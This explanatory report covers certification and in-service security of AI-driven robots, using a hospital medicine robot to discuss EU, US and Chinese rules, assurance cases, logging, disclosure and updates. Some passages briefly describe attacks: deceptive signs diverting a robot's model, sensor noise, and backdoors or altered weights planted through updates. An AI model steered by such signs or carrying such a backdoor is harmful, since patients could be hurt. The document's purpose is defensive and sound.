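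All three can cover sensors and actuators indirectly, since a camera image is an input to a model and a wheel command is an output. They do not specify how to test a lidar with a hostile laser, how quickly a robot must stop or how much force its arm may use. A developer might meet a general requirement for adversarial testing by using altered image files, without ever putting an altered printed sign in front of a camera. The certifier has to add the physical tests and take the limits on movement from safety standards.

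### The United States and China

The United States has no general law like the CRA and relies on rules for particular sectors. The FDA reviews the security of medical devices before sale, but carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the regulator can order a recall if it finds a defect. Self-certification gets new vehicles onto the market quickly, but the first outside check of a car's AI model may come after an accident.

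The US government also restricts products by their origin. A 2025 Commerce Department rule bars connected cars, starting with model year 2027, whose automated driving or communications software comes from companies linked to China or Russia. The rule may keep out suppliers that a hostile government could pressure, but it does not measure how well the remaining software resists attack, and that software can still have weaknesses such as default passwords.

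China makes more use of state standards. Its national standard GB 44495 has been compulsory for new vehicle types since January 2026 and will extend to existing types in 2028. Like UN Regulation 155, it covers the carmaker's management system, but it also sets technical requirements and tests for the vehicle, which makes two laboratories more likely to test the same things.

China is also preparing standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI, and in early 2026 a committee under its industry ministry published a framework for them. The framework's six parts cover common terms, computing, limbs, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. It is a plan for writing standards, so a robot cannot be certified to the framework itself. A buyer should ask a Chinese supplier which individual standard its robot meets and whether that standard covers attacks.

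### When the model changes

A certificate covers the version the assessor examined, but manufacturers keep retraining their models. Strict assessors argue that a retrained model is a new product, so the count of failure-free trials must restart from zero.

Manufacturers reply that full reassessment can make machines less secure. Suppose a company retrains its model every month and each assessment takes eight weeks. The approved version would be about two months behind, and the robots would keep any weakness that newer versions had fixed. Old approvals can also discourage improvement. Cooley explains that under the AI Act, a manufacturer can keep selling a model that was on the market before the deadline without meeting the new duties, as long as its design doesn't materially change.

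The CRA takes a middle course, requiring a fresh assessment if a change affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary of the Commission's guidance, adds that manufacturers need not repeat tests for aspects the change does not affect. Retraining the medicine robot's model would invalidate all the tests with signs, but not the tests of the speed cap and the drawer lock. A robot whose safety depends less on its model is therefore cheaper to recertify.

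Ma and colleagues argue that certifying a robot's behaviour once is fundamentally insufficient, even if nobody changes the model, because an action's safety depends on the physical state at the time. This is a strong argument against relying on a certificate for the planner, but a weaker one against certifying a scanner that measures the distance to the patient each time.

The CRA may also leave a gap when the hospital does the retraining. Someone other than the original manufacturer takes on the manufacturer's duties if they both substantially modify a product and make it available on the market. A hospital that retrains the model only for its own twelve robots does not appear to be making a product available on the market. If so, the old declaration would no longer describe the robots, and nobody would have to write a new one.

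### Certified parts in an uncertified whole

Certifying parts saves work, because once a laboratory has spent months attacking a security chip, every robot maker that buys the chip can use the result. The CRA supports this by requiring manufacturers to exercise due diligence on components from other companies, and requiring the makers of those components to supply the information needed to integrate them securely.

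The argument against relying on such certificates is that a machine can be unsafe even when each of its parts is sound, as happened with the robot whose speed limit was raised. Li and colleagues describe how a weakness in perception can spread to planning and then to movement, with more serious effects in more autonomous robots.

Certificates for parts remain useful if somebody checks the conditions attached to them. A scanner's certificate might be valid only up to a maximum approach speed, and a chip's only if the manufacturer has disabled the debug port. The robot's maker should list every such condition and test it on the finished machine. Under the CRA, only the maker of a default-class robot has to vouch for the combination of parts, so a hospital has good reason to pay for an outside review.

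### One certificate or additions to sector rules

Supporters of a single certificate for physical AI can point to the medicine robot, which is not fully covered by the rules for factories, vehicles or medical devices. The same vision-language-action model might control a factory arm one year and a hospital robot the next, and a poisoned model would be dangerous in both. One certificate would also spare a small company from proving the same things to several authorities.

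Opponents of a general certificate argue that the danger depends on the setting. Stopping is usually right for a delivery robot, but it can be wrong for a car or an exoskeleton. A general certificate would have to leave out such details or become enormous. It could also add paperwork, since the sector rules would still apply. The EU moved AI in machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime partly to avoid that kind of overlap.

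The work of Yang and colleagues suggests how to divide the task. In their example of a driverless car, limits on data collection carry over largely unchanged from digital AI, while functional safety certification and compliance with traffic rules have no digital counterpart. A common module could therefore cover the model's origin, its signatures and its resistance to published attacks. Sector rules would add the safe state, the stopping distance and the pass marks. This would be easier to introduce than a new certificate, and it would close the gap for the medicine robot if at least one sector's rules covered that robot.

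### Compulsory or voluntary

Voluntary schemes attract companies that already take security seriously. The exoskeleton maker that refused to accept vulnerability reports probably wouldn't volunteer for a laboratory test. Buyers also can't see most security flaws before they pay, so careful manufacturers may lose sales to less careful ones that charge less. Both are good reasons to make basic requirements compulsory.

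The main counterargument is the burden on small companies. A robot maker with ten employees needs much the same threat model as one with a thousand, but has fewer sales to pay for it. The EU has tried to reduce this burden through the CRA, which provides for simpler technical documentation, lower assessment fees and official test environments for small firms. The guidance announced in the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* contains 67 practical examples, with particular attention to smaller companies.

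This help reduces paperwork without lowering the required level of security. According to Orrick, a manufacturer may not use its costs or commercial strategy to decide how much risk is acceptable. This rule is fair to patients, because a small company's robot can hurt them as badly as a large company's, but it may lead some small companies to leave the market.

A sensible compromise would be to require cheap, basic security measures from every company and let companies declare their own compliance, unless a failure of the AI model could injure someone despite the machine's other safeguards. In that case, outside testing would be compulsory. A small company could then avoid the most expensive assessment by adding an independent scanner and a fixed speed cap.

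### The medicine robot's assurance case

A hospital that buys the robot in early 2027 will receive a declaration under the Machinery Regulation but probably not one under the CRA. The CRA's security requirements apply to a robot sold before 11 December 2027 only if somebody substantially modifies it after that date. Even then, according to Orrick, the manufacturer does not have to make the whole product comply. From December 2027, EU countries must ensure that public buyers take compliance with the CRA into account, so a public hospital can ask for a plan to comply.

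The hospital could also ask for an IEC 62443-4-1 certificate for the maker's development process and a Common Criteria certificate for the key chip. If it can afford only one further assessment, it should choose an outside review of the assurance case, because neither certificate covers the whole robot.

The top claim might be: "In this hospital, with this software version, an attacker described in the threat model cannot use the robot to cause serious harm." The first level of the case could look like this, with invented evidence.

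| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker cannot make the robot hit a patient | The motor drive caps the speed at 1.4 m/s, and the scanner stops the robot without using AI | Stopping distance of 0.77 metres; failed attempts to change the cap over the network | Wet floors; people walking towards the robot; an arm above the scanner's beam |
| An attacker cannot give a patient the wrong drug | The pharmacist signs each order on a separate device, and the drawer needs a nurse's badge | Penetration test; rejected false orders | Someone steals a badge or takes over the pharmacist's device |
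| A sign can cause a delay but no serious harm | Signs cannot change an order, the speed cap or the drawer lock | 300 independent trials without a diversion; staff drill for urgent deliveries | Untested signs and spoken commands |
| Breaking into one robot does not give control of the others | Each robot has its own key, and the software accepts only signed updates | Inspection of two robots; certificate for the key chip | Someone steals the manufacturer's signing key or takes over the fleet manager |

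A good reviewer would challenge the first row, because a stopping distance of 0.77 metres is enough only if the patient 0.8 metres away is standing still. A patient walking towards the robot at 1 m/s would cover 0.9 metres in the 0.9 seconds the robot takes to stop. Avoiding a collision would therefore take 1.67 metres, more than twice what the scanner allows, and the robot would still be moving at about 1.1 m/s when it met the patient.

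The manufacturer could extend the scanner's trigger distance to 1.7 metres, which would cause more unnecessary stops in busy corridors. It could instead lower the speed cap to just under 0.7 m/s, which would double delivery times. If it did neither, it would have to limit the claim to people standing still, and the hospital would have to keep the robot out of corridors where patients walk.

The 300 clean trials in the third row do not support a claim that signs never divert the robot. They are enough for the narrower claim in the table because the cap, the scanner, the signed order and the drawer lock still work when a sign does divert it. The hospital's managers should sign the list of remaining doubts, since they are accepting those risks on behalf of patients who have no say in the purchase.

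## Keeping the machine secure in service

Once the medicine robots are in service, the hospital and the manufacturer have to monitor them, investigate odd behaviour, report attacks, patch flaws, repeat any tests a patch affects and eventually retire the robots. The hospital and the manufacturer depend on each other for most of this. The hospital sees how its own robots behave, but only the manufacturer can compare them with robots elsewhere and sign new software.

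### Fault, adaptation or attack

Suppose a hospital robot that delivers medicine starts stopping outside Ward 5 for no visible reason. The cause could be a dirty lidar, a reflection from new floor polish, a retrained model or someone pointing a laser at the sensor. The cause is harder to identify when a learned model controls the robot, because the model is meant to adjust the robot's behavior when its surroundings change.

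The research firm Gartner warned in November 2026 that staff may mistake the effects of an attack for this normal adaptation. *"로봇 오작동인 줄 알았는데 해킹?"* (장, 2026) reports that Gartner is mainly concerned about slight noise added to camera, lidar or radar signals. Gartner cites research in which such attacks pushed machines up to 8 metres off their path or made them detect obstacles that weren't there. It also says that most industrial systems do not yet use physical AI, so it is warning of a problem it expects rather than reporting a count of attacks.

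Operators can also make the opposite mistake and treat a misconfiguration as an attack. In February, Gartner (2026) predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. If that happened, an operator who assumed it was an attack could waste hours looking for an intruder.

Gartner advises checking the machine's actual movement with sensors that the AI does not use, and switching to a preset safe mode when something looks abnormal. This protects people before anyone knows the cause.

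The monitoring must not slow the robot down. Gartner warns that even 15 milliseconds of delay from network inspection can disrupt real-time control. The medicine robot has only about 21 milliseconds to spare between detection and braking, so the hospital should analyse a copy of the traffic on a separate computer. The hospital should also monitor logins and updates on the fleet manager, since Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will target credentials, cloud services and update channels.

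### Records that help to find the cause

Four kinds of record are particularly useful. For the robot outside Ward 5, they might point to different causes:

| Record | Points to a fault | Points to normal change | Points to an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | False obstacles follow one robot everywhere | All the robots slow down near the new beds | False obstacles appear to every robot in one place, at irregular times |
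| Model version | Only one of twelve robots with the same model misbehaves | The behaviour changed on the day of a signed update | The model file matches no version the manufacturer released |
| Commands issued | The wheels do not do what the command says | A new route follows a change to the map | A movement has no matching delivery order |
| Overrides by the safety layer | Overrides increase slowly as the brakes wear | Overrides rise after building work narrows a corridor | Overrides cluster in front of one poster |

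These clues are not proof, because a reflection from a window also stays in one place and comes and goes with the sun. Staff can narrow down the cause by sending a different robot along the same route, then covering the window.

Engineers can also replay the recorded sensor data through the same version of the model on a test bench. If the model produces the same commands, it was responding to what the sensors reported, and the engineers should examine the sensors and the corridor. If the commands differ, something may have altered the software or the commands on the robot. Some models' outputs are partly random, so the robot also has to record the random values.

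A version number is weak evidence of what software a robot is running, because an intruder can alter the software and leave the number unchanged. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes how compromised hardware could let attackers change a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The robot should therefore log a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file, calculated by a part that the main computer cannot alter. Huang and colleagues point out that the unprotected debug port on the Go2 robot dog prevents the owner from verifying the software at all.

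To protect its log, the robot should send entries to a separate server every few seconds. Each entry should include a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it, so that deletions can be detected.

### Storage and privacy

Video takes up most of the storage space. If each robot's cameras produce 1 megabyte of compressed video a second, twelve robots working 12 hours a day will fill about 518 gigabytes a day, or 15.6 terabytes a month. Records of distances, speeds, commands and overrides might need only 4 kilobytes a second per robot, so a year of them would take about as much space as a day and a half of video.

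The hospital can keep the small records for years and save video only around unusual events. If a robot keeps 90 seconds of video for each of 20 events a day, it stores about 4 per cent of its video. This method misses attacks that trigger no event, such as a sign that sends the robot smoothly to the wrong ward. Late and failed deliveries should therefore count as events, and the robot should also save some random clips.

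Privacy is a stronger reason than cost to limit video, because the cameras record patients who cannot easily avoid them. Blurring faces helps, but blurring all text would remove the evidence of a deceptive sign. A reasonable compromise is to encrypt the clips, require two people to open them and delete them after 30 days unless someone is investigating an incident. If a backdoor is discovered on day 31, investigators will have the commands but no video. The hospital should understand and accept that loss when it adopts the policy.

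Logs can also leak. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of Alias Robotics found that robots from the Chinese maker Unitree were sending undisclosed data, possibly including sound and pictures, to servers in China. The hospital should keep the full logs and give the manufacturer only the extracts it needs.

Deleting records can be an offence once an investigation has begun. In South Korea, an online service provider that disobeys an order to preserve data faces up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won, according to 국가인공지능전략위원회.

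### When outsiders find a flaw

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, the manufacturer fixes it, and the two publish the details at an agreed time. This lets owners install a patch before attackers learn how to exploit the flaw, but only if the manufacturer responds.

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre contacted Unitree in May 2025 about a Bluetooth flaw that let attackers take full control of several of its robots. An attack could also spread from one robot to the next. Unitree stopped replying in July, and the two researchers published the flaw on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes. Publication may have sped up the fixes, but it also told attackers about the flaw before owners had a patch. Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to put the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and switch off Bluetooth in the meantime.

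Unitree handled a later report much better. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes how Olivier Laflamme found a way to take over the company's G1 humanoid robot. Unitree fixed the cloud part of the problem within about two months and paid him $5,000 for his findings. The flaws in the robot's firmware are harder and slower to fix. A buyer should therefore ask a manufacturer how long its recent repairs took, with separate figures for the cloud and the robot.

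Owners can be unresponsive too. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that a British police force testing a vulnerable Unitree robot ignored his attempts to warn it. A hospital needs a published address for security reports and someone to read them.

South Korea does not yet have a general system for coordinated disclosure of security flaws. Entering a network without permission is illegal there, even to help, so the existing reward scheme covers only products. In 2025 the scheme received 2,525 reports and paid rewards for 781, but only three flaws were made public, down from 71 in 2020. Companies do not have to fix the flaws that researchers report.

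The committee's plan of 25 February 2026 would change this in three stages: a pilot with perhaps five to ten organisations in 2026, wider voluntary use by the end of 2027, and then new laws. Each organisation would publish rules for testing its systems, and researchers who followed them would be protected from prosecution. The plan gives 90 days as an example deadline for repairs. KISA would receive and sort reports for small companies.

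The plan would let researchers probe live networks and services at any time, as long as they follow the organisation's rules. This suits a website better than a robot, because a test command could move the robot into a patient. A hospital's rules should restrict movement tests to a spare robot or the researcher's own. Ninety days is too long to leave a collision risk in place, so the hospital would need a temporary measure within hours.

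### The EU's reporting duty

Most of the CRA applies from December 2027, but its reporting duty has been in force since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers have to report both attacks that exploit a vulnerability in their product and severe incidents that affect its security. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the deadlines.

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
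|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Notification with a first assessment | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix becoming available | Within a month of the 72-hour notification |

The manufacturer files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to the national response teams concerned and to ENISA, not to the public. In September, Markovic (2026) confirmed in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform was live.

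The duty covers a flaw only if there is "reliable evidence that it has been abused by a malicious actor", according to the legal test quoted in Brombach's *CRA Reporting* (2026). A flaw that a researcher has only demonstrated does not trigger it. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), a manufacturer becomes "aware" when an initial assessment gives it reasonable certainty. If the hospital reports a changed speed limit on Monday morning and the manufacturer confirms an attack at 3 p.m. on Tuesday, the early warning is due by 3 p.m. on Wednesday.

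Good logs matter legally because a manufacturer with poor records may take weeks to tell an attack from a fault, and its 24-hour reporting period starts only after that. Deceptive signs are also hard to classify, because whoever puts one up exploits a weakness in the robot without breaking into it. The cautious course is to report a sign that has diverted robots.

The CRA's duty to report exploited vulnerabilities also covers robots sold before December 2027, but its duty to fix vulnerabilities generally does not. The manufacturer of a robot bought in early 2027 may have to tell the authorities about an exploited flaw without having to repair it under the CRA. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, so a manufacturer that never produces a fix doesn't face that deadline. This gives buyers another reason to put repair deadlines in the purchase contract.

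### Updating the medicine robot's model

Suppose the hospital buys new beds and the robot's perception model often fails to recognise them. Before the manufacturer retrains the model with pictures of the beds, it checks where the pictures came from and who could have altered them, because an attacker could use the update to plant a backdoor.

Next, the manufacturer runs the old and new models on the same 2,000 recorded scenes. The old model misses an obstacle in 20 scenes and the new one in 12. If the old model got nine of those 12 scenes right, and six of the nine show drip stands, the update has reduced the total number of misses but introduced a new danger. The manufacturer should compare the models scene by scene and correct the problem before going further.

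The corrected model then goes through the timing tests and 300 new trials with deceptive signs. At 40 a day, the trials alone take about eight days. The earlier tests of the speed cap and the drawer lock remain valid.

On the wards, one robot first runs the new model in the background while the old model drives, and engineers examine every case where the two models' outputs differ. The new model then drives one robot, then three, and finally all twelve. A gradual release limits the harm from a bad update but leaves most of the robots unpatched for longer.

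The hospital must be able to return to the old model if the new one fails. This conflicts with the rule that robots should block old software. One solution is to let the robot return only to the previous version, for a limited time and with a new signature from the manufacturer.

Not every update needs this much work:

| Decision | Examples for the medicine robot |
|---|---|
| Ship at once, after a brief check on one robot | Replace a stolen password; close an unused port; patch a login program without changing how the robot moves |
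| Repeat the affected tests first | Retrain the perception model; encrypt the link between the scanner and the brakes; replace the lidar |
| Get a new assessment or approval | Raise the speed cap; replace the scanner with a learned model; add a function for diagnosing illness |

Whether an update requires a fresh assessment depends on the law as well as the engineering. Under the CRA guidance summarised by Orrick, an update that significantly alters the product's security risks can require one. Even after a minor update, the manufacturer must keep its risk assessment up to date. It must also review its tests as new threats appear, rather than repeat the same ones each year. Carmakers face a similar decision about updates under UN Regulation 156.

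### Changes approved in advance

A medical device manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to the FDA to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, such as retraining the model, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release changes that follow it without applying again.

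A plan for a robot that counted as a medical device might allow its model to be retrained on new beds and trolleys, provided that the retrained model missed no more obstacles of any type than the old one and passed the sign tests. The plan would not allow a new camera or a higher speed. The medicine robot is probably not a medical device, but the hospital could put a similar plan in its contract.

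Such a plan is less helpful in an emergency, because it covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw, and the manufacturer still has to complete the promised tests. A change made without those tests falls outside the authorisation. Changing the plan itself generally requires another FDA review.

Manufacturers do not need a plan for many urgent patches, because the FDA generally does not require a new application for a change that only strengthens cybersecurity and has no other effect on the device. Retraining a model to resist a newly published sign is harder, because it may also change how the model recognises patients. A good plan would cover such retraining from the start, with a shorter set of tests that the FDA had already accepted.

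Meanwhile, the hospital can reduce what the robot does. It could stop the robot from acting on any text it reads, halve its speed or have nurses deliver urgent medicines. The hospital should test these restricted modes before it needs them, so it can switch to one the same day.

### When support ends

The CRA requires at least five years of support unless the product is expected to be used for less time. Orrick adds that the period must reflect how long people will use the product, so five years would be hard to justify for a robot built to last 15. But the rule does not help with older robots or a manufacturer that goes bankrupt.

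Secure boot can become an obstacle once the manufacturer stops supporting a machine, because nobody else can repair the software without defeating that protection. Mayoral-Vilches made a similar point about Unitree's robots: "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." A hospital can prepare by requiring the manufacturer to give a third party its source code and a means of signing updates. The third party would release them if support ended early, but it would also become another target for thieves.

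The hospital should first cut an unsupported robot's outside connections. CIO Dive reports similar advice from the Gartner analyst Katell Thielemann, who recommends disconnecting critical devices from the internet and monitoring any remote access that remains. The hospital can also give the robots their own network and turn off Bluetooth. Isolation does not protect against deceptive posters or prevent the model's gradual loss of accuracy.

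The next step is to give the robot less dangerous work, such as carrying clean linen through a service corridor at half speed, with its text reading disabled and no medicines in its drawer. Its scanner and brakes would still need regular tests and spare parts.

The hospital should take the robot out of service if a known flaw could defeat the scanner or the speed cap and no other safeguard can make up for it. It should also do so if nobody can supply parts for the scanner or the speed cap. Before selling or scrapping the robot, staff should cancel its identity in the fleet manager, destroy its keys, and erase its maps, logs and Wi-Fi password. If the storage has failed and can't be erased, they should destroy the storage chips.
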